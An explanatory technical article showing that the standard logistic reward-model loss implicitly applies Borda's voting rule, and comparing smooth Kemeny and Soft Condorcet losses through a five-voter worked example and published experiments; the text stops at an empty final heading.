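# Differentiable voting layers: writing the aggregation rule into gradient-based training

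## Voting rules, preference data and gradients

A differentiable voting layer is a voting rule written as a smooth function, so that a neural network can learn through it. It is mainly used to train language models on human judgments. Developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response each person prefers, and adjust the model towards the preferred ones. People disagree about what a good response is, but the developers end up with one model, so some step in training has to decide whose judgment prevails. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) starts from this observation and treats each training method as a voting rule, whether or not anyone chose it as one.

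Annotators often disagree about which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, a public dataset of 12,000 response pairs with three to five annotators per pair. Annotators preferred different responses in 24% of the pairs, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

Some disagreement among annotators is surely noise. If they are all trying to judge the same underlying quality, pooling more of their answers will bring the estimate closer to the truth. But *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that repeated annotations of the same response often form clusters or opposed camps, rather than scattering around a mean as noise would. *CoVal*, a dataset from OpenAI, suggests why. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four responses to each of a series of value-laden prompts and to write down what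 a good response should do. On a prompt about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted relevant Islamic context. More annotators would not uncover a correct answer there, so somebody has to decide how to weigh the two wishes.

### Five voters and three alternatives

The vocabulary comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. A *voter* is any source of preferences, such as an annotator, a reward model fitted to one person, or a written principle. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats principles as voters, so "prefer the more helpful response" and "prefer the less toxic response" each count as a voter. The *alternatives* are the options being compared, here usually candidate responses to a prompt.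 A *profile* is the collection of all voters' rankings, and an *aggregation rule*, or voting rule, maps a profile to a winner, a ranking or a probability distribution over alternatives.

Most of what follows needs only pairwise counts. The *preference share* η(a,b) is the fraction of voters who prefer a to b, and the *majority margin* is η(a,b) − η(b,a). A *Condorcet winner* is an alternative that a majority prefers to each other alternative in one-on-one comparisons.

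A profile from Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, will serve as the running example:

- two voters rank A first, then B, then C;
- three voters rank C first, then A, then B.

All five voters prefer A to B, so η(A,B) = 1. Three of the five prefer C to both A and B, so η(C,A) = η(C,B) = 0.6, both margins are 0.2, and C is the Condorcet winner.

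Five classical rules aggregate this profile differently. *Plurality* counts first places. *Borda's rule* gives an alternative one point each time a voter ranks it above another alternative. *Copeland's rule* scores each alternative by its head-to-head majority wins minus its losses, regardless of their margins. *Maximin* scores each alternative by its worst head-to-head result. *Kemeny's rule* returns the full ranking with the fewest disagreements with the voters, counting one disagreement each time a voter orders a pair the other way.

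| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 2 | 0 | 3 | C |
| Borda (points) | 7 | 2 | 6 | A |
| Copeland (wins minus losses) | 0 | −2 | 2 | C |
| Maximin (votes in worst contest) | 2 | 0 | 3 | C |
| Kemeny (disagreements in the best ranking with this alternative on top) | 5 | 10 | 4 | C |

Kemeny's ranking is C, A, B. Its four disagreements come from the two A-voters, each of whom puts both A and B above C.

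Borda is the only rule in the table that elects A, and it does so because B is on the ballot. The A-voters rank C below B, which puts C two points further behind A, and the C-voters rank A above B, which gives A three points. Without B, C beats A by three votes to two under every rule in the table. B therefore changes the winner even though nobody ranks it first and everybody prefers A to it. Either outcome is defensible, since A is nobody's last choice and most voters want C, and the preference data used for training don't determine which is right.

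The choice of voting rule is not always conscious, either. Hitzig and colleagues summarised their participants' views by averaging each response's position across the participants' rankings, then sorting the responses by that average. This is Borda's rule, though their post does not name it. For the five voters, it gives A an average position of 1.6, C 1.8 and B 2.6, so A ranks first.

Theorists compare voting rules by the conditions they satisfy. *Pareto optimality* requires the collective ranking to put a above b if every voter prefers a to b, so here A must rank above B. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking without cycles, the rule returns that ranking, which here is C, A, B. Arrow's theorem states that with three or more alternatives, no rule that produces a collective ranking for every profile can satisfy Pareto optimality, order each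 pair solely by how the voters order that pair, and avoid making one voter a dictator. Borda violates the second of these conditions because its ordering of A and C depends on where voters place B.

Majority preferences can be cyclic even when each voter's ranking is consistent. Suppose three voters rank the alternatives A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a *majority cycle*, and there is no Condorcet winner. All five rules produce a tie with these three voters. When the majorities differ in size, the rules break the cycle in different places.

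### From comparisons to a trained model

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard route from judgments to behaviour, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare two responses to a prompt, and each comparison becomes a record of the form "this response over that one". Developers then fit a *reward model*, a network that gives any response a single score. The *score gap* Δ is the model's score for a minus its score for b, and the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers a to b with probability

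σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

Fitting means choosing scores that make the recorded choices likely. The developers minimise the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−Δ)), summed over all records, where Δ is the preferred response's score minus the other's. The loss for one record is 0.69 when Δ is 0, 0.13 when Δ is 2, and 2.13 when Δ is −2.

The five voters yield fifteen such records: five for A over B, three each for C over A and C over B, and two each for A over C and B over C. The reward model is trained on these partly contradictory comparisons without voter identities, and it must give each response a single score. With unlimited data and an unconstrained score for each response, minimizing the logistic loss ranks A first, as Borda's rule does.

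In the last stage, the language model, or *policy*, learns to produce high-scoring responses without moving too far from its starting point. Halpern and colleagues give a closed form for the ideal result, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is its score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. With β = 10, a lead of half a point multiplies the odds in favour of the leading response by e^5, or about 148, so it matters a good deal which of two closely matched responses the earlier stage scored higher.

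### Why a hard rule gives no gradient

Developers who don't want Borda's rule could replace it with another voting rule, but gradient-based training makes this difficult.

A *loss* is a function that turns the model's outputs and the data into one number, which is lower for a better fit. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. These rates of change are called the *gradient*. A *layer* is one step of the computation between the network's input and output. The gradient is calculated backwards from the output, multiplying by each layer's derivative in turn. If a layer's derivative is zero, the gradient is also zero for everything before that layer.

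Textbook voting rules have this defect. Kemeny's count of disagreements with the five voters can serve as a loss. If B's score is fixed at 0 and C's at 1, the loss depends only on A's score. When A's score is below 0, the model's ranking is C, B, A and the loss is 9. Between 0 and 1, the ranking is C, A, B and the loss is 4. Above 1, the ranking is A, C, B and the loss is 5. The loss is constant except for jumps at the two ties. A model that starts with A at 2 has a loss of 5, one more than the minimum, but the gradient there is zero, so it gives no indication that A's score should come down.

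The same thing happens when the rule sits inside the network and works on each voter's scores. Suppose one of the three C-voters scores C at 0.90 and A at 0.80. Raising A to 0.89 changes neither the ranking nor the outcome. Raising it to 0.91 reverses the majority, and A becomes the Condorcet winner. An and Du (2026), in *Methods and Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that many voting rules behave this way, with the winner staying constant over large regions and changing abruptly at their borders.

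The solution is to replace each hard comparison with a smooth one. Lanctot and colleagues replace the step from 0 to 1 with the logistic curve σ(Δ/τ), where Δ is the score gap and the *temperature* τ sets the width over which the curve rises. At τ = 1, a score gap of 1 counts as 0.73 of a win, and the curve still has a slope of about 0.2. At τ = 0.1, the same gap counts as 0.99995 of a win, almost the same as under the hard rule, but the slope falls to about 0.0005. In all the constructions, a sharper function comes closer to the voting rule but gives the network a smaller gradient for any pair that is not already near a tie.

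Lanctot and colleagues instead set out to rank game-playing agents and other AI systems from their results. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, January 2026) proposes treating the choice of loss in reward modelling as a choice of voting rule, and designing losses accordingly, under the name "differential voting". They cite Arrow's theorem as motivation, reasoning that if no rule has every desirable property, a field that relies on a single loss has accepted one compromise without discussing it. A month later, An and Du's review coined the broader term "differentiable social choice", which also covers auctions, participatory budgeting and delegated voting.

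### Where a rule can enter

The loss is only one of the places where developers can set the rule, and the alternatives differ in what they require.

A developer can take a vote before training starts, when setting the labels. Three of the five voters prefer C to A, which the developer can record as a soft label of 0.6 or, by majority vote, as a win for C. The majority vote discards the two dissenting preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects use majority labels and treat the disagreement as noise, which replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models on both kinds of label and compares them as separate methods. A majority vote requires several judgments of the same pair; with only one annotator per pair, the label is just that annotator's choice.

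Changing the loss changes the penalty for predicting a recorded comparison wrongly, but not the records themselves. The logistic loss keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in a wrong order, whereas a loss that levels off at 1 roughly counts errors, as Kemeny's rule does. A *voting loss* here is a per-comparison loss whose *population optimum*, the set of scores that minimises it with unlimited data, ranks the alternatives as some voting rule would. It works on anonymous comparisons and can be used in existing training code. An and colleagues prove results about this optimum but do not claim that a training run will reach it.

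A *forward voting layer* takes each voter's separate scores as input and returns collective scores or winning probabilities. The network can therefore apply the voting rule to every new prompt, including prompts that no annotator saw. This requires the developer to model each voter, whether a person, a group or a principle, and to run all of those models. Some layers apply a fixed formula, some solve a small optimisation problem, and others learn the rule from examples.

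Finally, the rule can enter when the policy is trained, without first reducing preferences to a single score. Nash learning from human feedback trains the language model against rival policies to produce responses that people prefer in head-to-head comparisons. In its simplest form it leads to a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. For the five voters, this lottery always selects C. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly on the comparisons. Holliday and colleagues point out that the outcome at this stage depends on both the profile and the probabilities that the model assigned to the responses beforehand, so two developers who apply the same rule to the same voters can end up with different models. For one CoVal prompt, the base model Qwen2.5-7B had put about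 96% of its probability on one of the four responses before any votes were used.

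## The voting rule inside the standard logistic loss

A developer who fits a reward model with the logistic loss gets Borda's rule, even without intending to use a voting rule. Strictly, this holds when annotators have compared every pair of alternatives equally often, and often enough to reveal the true preference shares, and when the model can give each alternative any score. Practice departs from both of these idealised conditions, and later sections deal with the consequences. The ideal case is useful because it isolates how the loss itself treats disagreement.

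### The proof

Write r(a) for the model's score for alternative a. With complete data, the logistic loss is

L(r) = −Σ η(a,b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different alternatives. This is the loss from the previous section, because −log σ(Δ) equals log(1 + e^(−Δ)). The preference share η(a,b) weights each comparison by how many voters would make it.

Now move r(a) and hold the other scores fixed. Each opponent b contributes two terms to the loss, one from the voters who prefer a and one from those who prefer b:

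−η(a,b) · log σ(Δ) − η(b,a) · log σ(−Δ), with Δ = r(a) − r(b).

The derivative of −log σ(Δ) is σ(Δ) − 1, and the derivative of −log σ(−Δ) is σ(Δ). The two shares add up to 1, so the derivative of the whole expression simplifies to σ(Δ) − η(a,b), which is the predicted win rate minus the observed one. Summing over a's opponents gives

∂L/∂r(a) = Σ_b [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − η(a,b)].

Gradient descent therefore raises a's score whenever the model predicts too few wins for a in total, and lowers it when the model predicts too many. At the minimum the derivative is zero for every alternative:

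Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b η(a,b).

The right-hand side is a's Borda points divided by the number of voters. So the model has to match each alternative's total, but its prediction for any particular pair can be wrong.

We still need to show that a larger total means a higher score. The sum on the left omits a's comparison with itself, which would contribute σ(0) = ½. With that term added, the left side is the same function for every alternative, F(t) = Σ_c σ(t − r(c)), evaluated at t = r(a). Every term of F increases with t, so F does too. Therefore r(a) is greater than r(b) exactly when a has more Borda points than b. Halpern and colleagues give essentially this proof.

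Adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss, so the data determine only the gaps between scores. The loss may also have no minimum at finite scores, because raising the score of a response that wins all its comparisons always lowers the loss. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, quote the condition that rules this out, which the mathematician Lester Ford published in 1957. However the alternatives are divided into two groups, each group must contain one that has beaten a member of the other at least once. Where the condition fails, a small penalty on squared scores keeps them finite. The penalty does not change the ranking, because it only adds another increasing term to F.

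### The fitted scores for the five voters

For the running example, the conditions at the minimum are:

- A's two predicted win rates must sum to 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4;
- C's must sum to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2;
- B's must sum to 0 + 0.4 = 0.4.

Solving these numerically puts A about 0.31 above C, and C about 1.24 above B. Those gaps imply the following win rates.

| Comparison | Share of the voters | Share the fitted model predicts |
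|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| A over C | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| C over B | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The predicted rates add up to the correct totals, with 0.82 + 0.58 = 1.40 for A, 0.42 + 0.78 = 1.20 for C, and 0.18 + 0.22 = 0.40 for B.

However, the model's individual predictions are wrong. It predicts that 58% of voters prefer A to C, when only 40% do. All three predictions are off by 18 percentage points. With three alternatives, the errors must be equal in size because each alternative takes part in two comparisons, and its errors in those two must cancel.

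Requiring C to score at least as high as A raises the minimum total loss over the fifteen records from 8.39 to 8.47, or about 1%. This constrained minimum is a tie, with A and C both 1.39 above B. At the tie, the model predicts win rates totalling 1.3 for A and 1.3 for C, which is too low for A and too high for C, so gradient descent raises A's score and lowers C's.

With β = 10 at the policy stage, as before, the gap of 0.31 still multiplies the odds of A against C by about 21.

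### Why a single pair gives the opposite answer

An and colleagues prove that, for one isolated pair, the logistic loss at temperature 1 has its minimum at Δ = log(η/(1 − η)), which is positive exactly when a majority prefers a. This seems to contradict all of the above. If the dataset held only the five comparisons between A and C, the same loss would elect C, putting it ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

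Fitted separately, the three pairs have optimal score gaps of 0.41 for C over A, 0.41 for C over B, and infinity for A over B. Fitted together, the pairs have to share scores, and no three scores produce all three gaps. If C is 0.41 above both A and B, then A and B have equal scores, which fits very poorly with a comparison that A wins unanimously. The minimum of the loss is a compromise in which separating A from B raises A's score above C's.

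The Bradley–Terry assumption is exactly true for some preference profiles. Hamilton and colleagues describe the condition for this, which is due to the statistician I. J. Good. For every three alternatives a, b and c, the odds of a beating c must equal the odds of a beating b times the odds of b beating c. When this holds, the model reproduces every preference share, and Borda's ranking coincides with the majority ranking. The five voters' preferences are far from meeting this condition. The odds of C beating A are 1.5 and the odds of A beating B are infinite, so the odds of C beating B should also be infinite, but they are only 1.5.

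When they aren't satisfied, information gets lost. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores depend only on the win totals. In a different group of five voters, two rank A, C, B, and one each ranks A, B, C; C, A, B; and C, B, A. The Borda points are again 7 for A, 6 for C and 2 for B, so the fitted scores are identical to those above. Yet in this group three of the five prefer A to C, and A is the Condorcet winner. Nobody who has only the scores can tell which group produced them. A developer who wants the majority's choice therefore can't recover it by processing the reward model's output, and has to change the labels or the loss, or use a method that keeps the pairwise information.

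According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues showed that standard training respects pairwise majorities and elects the Condorcet winner if a single evaluator labels each pair. This is consistent with the theorem, at least on the recorded labels. With one label per pair, every recorded share is 0 or 1, so an alternative's Borda points equal the number of contests it wins, and an alternative that wins all its contests has the most points. But each label reflects only one person's view, so the winner among the labels may not be the winner in the population.

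### From chess tournaments to hidden context

The mathematics is much older than reward models. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) traces both the model and the standard algorithm for fitting it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, who wanted to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model in 1952, and it is now named after them. According to Halpern and colleagues, Zermelo already had the equation that sets predicted totals equal to observed totals, and several later authors rediscovered it.

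All of them assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the data. Under that assumption Borda and majority rule agree, so they had little reason to ask which of the two the fit implements. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) stated the theorem in roughly its present form, as a result about voting.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) brought this result to reward modelling in *Distributional Preference Learning* and widened its scope. They define *hidden context* as anything that affects people's judgments but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator was following, or momentary lapses of attention. The recorded preference shares average over all of these, and the proof above uses only the shares. The reward model therefore combines hidden contexts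 by Borda's rule, whether or not they correspond to different people.

Their main illustration is a chatbot that advises American high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of value from the information and 20% gain ten. Including it adds 1.2 units of value per user on average, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out, so the fitted model scores including it 1.39 lower than leaving it out.

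This is a real problem, but another voting rule would not solve it. With only two alternatives, Borda and majority rule are the same, and Copeland or Kemeny would leave the grant out too. The problem arises because a comparison records which response a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value from such data, even with unlimited comparisons. They also show that if the hidden context only adds noise that is independent and identically distributed across alternatives, then under mild conditions Borda's ranking is the ranking by average value. So the default does well when annotators disagree through carelessness, but becomes contentious when they want different things.

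A small synthetic experiment in the same paper distinguishes Borda from average value more clearly. The alternatives are numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone values alternative a at a. From 0.8 upwards, half the judgments value it at 2a and half at zero, so the average value is still a and alternative 1 has the highest average. But Borda ranks 0.79 above 1. Alternative 0.79 beats a randomly drawn opponent 89% of the time, and alternative 1 only 55%, because half the judgments put it at the bottom. The scores Siththaranjan and colleagues obtained by standard training closely followed the Borda curve, including the drop at 0.8.

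They also tested language-model reward models on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model's input does not include the criterion used for each comparison. The test used prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a chatbot, each paired with one safe and one harmful response.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons |
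|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both sets of labels ended up between the two criteria, at a balance no one had specified. This is good evidence that pooling labels resolves a conflict without anyone explicitly choosing how. It is weaker evidence about Borda in particular, since almost any way of blending the labels would give an intermediate result.

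### Is Borda a bad default?

Borda has a respectable defence. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring breadth of acceptability, because a response does well if people tend to prefer it to most of the alternatives, even if it loses to some of them. Avoiding answers that a large minority hates is a sensible aim for a single model that has to serve everybody. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an equivalent description, in which Borda replaces each judge's valuation of a response with its percentile among the alternatives before averaging. That caps the influence of people with extreme preferences. The cap hurts the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but it also stops a small group with extreme views from dictating the outcome.

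If every voter prefers a to b, every voter gives a at least one more point than b, so Borda ranks a higher. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that Borda therefore satisfies Pareto optimality, though not pairwise majority consistency. The reward model also satisfies Pareto optimality if each alternative's score can be set independently, but it may not if the model's architecture ties the scores together.

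A Condorcet winner can lose under Borda, as C does with the five voters, but it can't come last. As *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* explains, ranking alternatives by Borda points is the same as ranking them by the sum of their majority margins, and these sums average zero across the alternatives. For the five voters, the sums are +4 votes for A, +2 for C and −6 for B. A Condorcet winner has only positive margins, so its sum is always above average.

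The obvious objection is that C loses even though three of the five voters rank it first. Borda therefore overrides an outright majority, not just a series of head-to-head results. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same profile, with colours as the alternatives, and calls the outcome counterintuitive.

A defender of Borda can reply that the two A-voters seem to care more, because they put C two places below A, while the three C-voters put A only one place below C. Two voters times two places gives A four points, and three voters times one place gives C three, so A wins by one. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) discusses a principled version of this reply by the economist Eric Maskin. Maskin would relax the condition of Arrow's theorem that Borda violates, letting the collective order of two alternatives also depend on how many others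 each voter places between them. Borda is the only rule that satisfies this weaker condition together with several further ones. The weaker condition by itself allows other rules, some of which Gendler considers.

The reply is more convincing for elections than for reward models. The number of places between two alternatives in a ranking measures strength of feeling only if the alternatives are reasonably spread out. In training, the alternatives are whatever responses the developer happened to sample, and B might be a slightly worse paraphrase of A. Near-copies and uneven sampling can both change the Borda winner without any change in what people want.

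Critics also complain that Borda rewards blandness. Favoring broadly acceptable answers seems fair on a divisive political question, but less suitable when the prompt asks for a poem, where a distinctive response may delight some readers and annoy others, and a broadly acceptable one can seem mediocre. The loss does not distinguish between these two kinds of prompt.

Finally, annotators can benefit from misreporting their preferences under Borda. If two of the three C-voters falsely report that they prefer B to A, A drops from 7 points to 5, B rises to 4, and C wins with 6. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) shows that public rankings of language models fitted with Bradley–Terry have the same weakness, and that a model's rank can be raised by votes on pairs that don't include it.

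## Kemeny's rule as a smooth loss

Kemeny's rule is the easiest of the classical rules to turn into a loss because its definition is already a count of errors. For a recorded comparison of a and b, let y be +1 if the voter preferred a and −1 if the voter preferred b, and let Δ be the model's score gap, as before. The model's ranking disagrees with the voter's preference when yΔ is negative.

With the logistic curve from the first section in place of the hard count, each record costs

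σ(−yΔ/τ) = 1 / (1 + e^(yΔ/τ)).

Each record of a tied pair adds ½ to the loss at any temperature. As τ shrinks, the loss from every other record approaches 0 or 1, and the total approaches the number of disagreements. Here are the totals over the five voters' fifteen records for two sets of scores, each with the alternatives one unit apart.

| τ | Scores C = 2, A = 1, B = 0 | Scores A = 2, C = 1, B = 0 |
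|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.73 | 5.60 |
| 0.5 | 4.73 | 5.09 |
| 0.1 | 4.0003 | 5.0000 |
| Hard count | 4 | 5 |

At τ = 1, Borda's ranking has the lower loss instead. A gap of one unit is then too small to count as a clear win, so putting A two units above B reduces the loss, because all five voters agree on that pair. This is therefore a Kemeny loss only if the gaps are large compared with τ.

The smooth loss is also the average hard count of disagreements over the random rankings we get by adding independent Gumbel noise with scale τ to every score and sorting the results. The difference between two Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution, so a lands above b with probability σ(Δ/τ). For the five voters, the smallest hard count is 4, so the average can't be lower and gets close to 4 only when almost every noisy ranking is C, A, B.

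### Gradients: why majorities win

For one record, the gradient of the smooth Kemeny loss with respect to Δ has size σ(yΔ/τ) · σ(−yΔ/τ) / τ. The logistic loss at the same temperature, log(1 + e^(−yΔ/τ)), has a gradient of size σ(−yΔ/τ) / τ. The Kemeny gradient is therefore the logistic gradient multiplied by the probability the model assigns to the voter's recorded choice.

| yΔ/τ | Logistic gradient × τ | Smooth Kemeny gradient × τ |
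|---|---|---|
| −8 (badly wrong) | 1.00 | 0.0003 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 0 (tied) | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| 4 (clearly right) | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The two losses differ mainly on pairs the model gets wrong. Under the logistic loss, a record's gradient grows as the model contradicts it more strongly. Suppose only A and C are on the ballot, and the model puts C ahead. As C's lead grows, the gradients from the two A-voters grow and those from the three C-voters shrink, until the two groups balance at the gap of 0.41 found earlier. Under the smooth Kemeny loss, all five voters have gradients of equal size at any given gap, so the three C-voters always outweigh the two A-voters and the gap keeps growing.

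The symmetry also means that the loss barely corrects large errors. At yΔ/τ = −4, the gradient is 0.018/τ, against 0.98/τ for the logistic loss. An and colleagues prove that the gradient always points in the direction that would correct the error, but a pair that starts out badly wrong may not move noticeably during training. Ignoring the contradicted records is sensible if they are slips, but if they come from a minority with settled views, those people lose their influence where the model departs furthest from what they want.

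### The consistency theorem

*Differential Voting* includes a theorem that links the optimum of this loss to Kemeny's rule. The theorem concerns model parameters that exactly minimise the expected loss over the whole population of comparisons, at each of a sequence of temperatures falling to zero. If these parameters have a limit point, and the model at that point ties none of the compared pairs, then its ranking has the fewest expected disagreements of any ranking the model can produce. That ranking is a Kemeny ranking if the model can produce one.

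The proof relies on the smooth cost of each record converging to 0 or 1 away from ties. Because the costs are bounded, their average converges too. The minimisers do at least as well as any other parameters at every temperature, so the limit of the minimisers does at least as well on the hard count.

The theorem needs the condition on ties because the paper's hard count includes a pair only if yΔ is negative, so a model that gave every response the same score would have no disagreements. The smooth loss adds ½ for every tie, so the same model would not get zero loss.

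Having a limit point is a more serious requirement. If nothing bounds the scores, the loss for the five voters has no minimum at any temperature, because spreading C, A and B further apart always lowers it. An and colleagues recognise this problem in their smooth Copeland loss and fix it with a penalty on squared score gaps, but they add no such penalty to the Kemeny loss, which has the same problem. The theorem therefore applies only when something else keeps the parameters finite, and the choice of that constraint affects which rule the developer gets.

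### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Lanctot and colleagues had already posted this loss in November 2024, under the name Soft Condorcet Optimization, and they presented it in May 2025 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. *Differential Voting* does not cite their paper. Their method gives each agent a rating, by default between 0 and 100, instead of using a reward model. Each vote ranks some of the agents by their results in a game or benchmark task.

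Their main theorem concerns Condorcet winners. Since σ(x) and σ(−x) add up to 1, the opposing votes on each pair largely cancel, leaving a constant plus one curve per pair weighted by the majority margin. For the five voters, writing A, B and C for the ratings, the loss is

4 + 5σ((B − A)/τ) + σ((A − C)/τ) + σ((B − C)/τ).

Raising C's rating lowers the last two terms and leaves the others unchanged. Raising any Condorcet winner's rating likewise lowers the loss, whatever the other ratings are, because all its margins are positive. Its optimal rating is therefore the highest one permitted. This holds at every temperature, whereas the consistency theorem requires τ to go to zero.

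But the winner may tie for the top score. For the five voters, the formula implies that the optimum puts both A and C at the upper limit if the range is narrower than about 2.9τ, because raising A further above B then reduces the loss more than keeping A below C.

Lanctot and colleagues compute the ratings in three ways. The simplest is gradient descent on random batches of votes, moving any rating that leaves the range back to its nearest edge. All ratings start at the middle of the range, so every gap is zero and every curve has the same slope. The first step therefore moves each rating in proportion to the sum of its majority margins. This produces Borda's ranking, with A first. C overtakes A only after the gap between A and B has grown large enough for their curve to flatten.

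With a learning rate of 0.01 and τ = 1, full gradient descent took 1,158 steps to reach the order C, A, B. It took 289 steps at τ = 0.5 and 4,661 at τ = 2, so the number of steps grows with the square of τ. Stopping the run early would have elected Borda's winner, even though the loss was designed for Kemeny's rule.

*Sigmoidal programming* is a branch-and-bound search that repeatedly divides the space of possible gaps and discards regions that can't contain the optimum. It is guaranteed to get within a chosen tolerance of the global minimum, but it needs a variable for every ordered pair of agents and can take exponential time. With up to four alternatives, it did as well as gradient descent. With five, it had numerical problems and ranked the Condorcet winner first in only 66% of the profiles that had one.

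### The convex variant elects A

The smooth Kemeny loss is not convex, so gradient descent may end up in a local minimum that is not the global one. Lanctot and colleagues' remaining method therefore uses a *Fenchel–Young loss*, which is convex and has no such minima. The method adds Gumbel noise to the ratings, sorts them, and compares each agent's position in the noisy ranking with its position in the vote. The gradient for an agent is the difference between the two positions, averaged over the noise.

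With the five voters, this variant puts A first. Lanctot and colleagues explain that its gradient depends on how many places an agent is out of position, not just on which pairs are in the wrong order. They also remark that it favours high win rates, as the chess rating system Elo does. At the minimum of the loss, each agent's average noisy position must equal its average position in the votes. Those averages follow Borda's order, which puts A first.

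The connection with Elo, which fits the Bradley–Terry model, is exact. With Gumbel noise of scale 1, the expected number of opponents that a beats in the noisy ranking is the sum of σ(r(a) − r(b)) over all opponents b. Matching average positions therefore means matching predicted win totals to observed ones, which is the condition at the minimum of the logistic loss. This Fenchel–Young loss has the same gradient as the logistic loss everywhere, so the two differ only by a constant. For the five voters, it gives the same scores as in the previous section. Lanctot and colleagues do not point out this equivalence, but it means that their experiments with the convex variant in effect test Borda's rule.

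### Elections, tournaments and Diplomacy

PrefLib is a public library of preference data from elections, sports and other sources. Lanctot and colleagues ran gradient descent on 12,680 of its profiles. For 865 of these, each with at most ten alternatives, they also computed the exact Kemeny ranking. The distance in the table is the fraction of pairs of alternatives that the two rankings order differently.

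| Number of alternatives | Profiles | Condorcet winner on top, if there is one | Mean distance from Kemeny's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 115 | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 162 | 100% | 0.005 |
| 6 | 109 | 99% | 0.043 |
| 10 | 80 | 97% | 0.023 |
| 51–100 | 567 | 92% | not computed |
| 201–500 | 4,540 | 98% | not computed |
| over 500 | 533 | 56% | not computed |

The largest distance in any group is 0.043, for six alternatives. Six alternatives form fifteen pairs, so the typical error is less than one pair. Gradient descent on the smooth loss therefore gets very close to Kemeny's rule for small profiles.

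The figure in the last row is probably low because the scores are too close together. Those profiles have 2,190 alternatives on average, so scores spread evenly between 0 and 100 would be about 0.05 apart, roughly a tenth of the τ of 0.5 that Lanctot and colleagues used there. At such small gaps, the loss is a poor approximation to counting wins and losses. Too few training steps would also produce a low figure, and the published results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

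The tournament experiment measures how well each method ranks players when data are missing. It simulates twenty players with known skills who meet in four-player contests, and varies the number of contests from 5 to 200. Soft Condorcet Optimization came closest to the true ranking when at least 59% of the pairs had never met. That threshold fell to 38% when the simulation matched players at random. Both results held for the sigmoid loss and the Fenchel–Young loss. Since the players have true skills, the votes differ only through noise. The experiment therefore shows that the methods estimate well from few data, but does not test how they settle real disagreements.

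The largest dataset has 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, among 52,958 human players. Lanctot and colleagues trained on 28,049 games and counted how many pairs of players per game the ratings ordered wrongly in the other 3,000, averaging over 50 random splits. Each game has 21 pairs, so random guessing would get 10.5 wrong on average.

| Method | Wrong pairs per test game |
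|---|---|
| Fenchel–Young loss | 8.05 |
| Smooth Kemeny loss | 8.10 |
| Elo | 8.34 |
| Copeland | 8.34 |
| Plurality | 8.57 |

The Fenchel–Young loss gave the best result, but it is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss, so the result does not show that Kemeny's rule beats the Bradley–Terry model. The Fenchel–Young loss's lead over Elo must come from how the ratings were fitted. Lanctot and colleagues fitted Elo to its optimum, but they reported the other two losses at the lowest points on their test curves, after about 600,000 and 190,000 steps. Both curves then rose, probably through overfitting. Stopping at the lowest point is a form of regularisation that Elo did not receive, and here it mattered more than the choice of voting rule.

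Other researchers have since used the method for its original purpose. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to merge rankings of sixteen candidates across several games, because there are too many possible orders to check one by one. Its ratings run from 0 to 1,000 with τ = 1, so the loss can become practically a hard count.

### Why no convex loss will do

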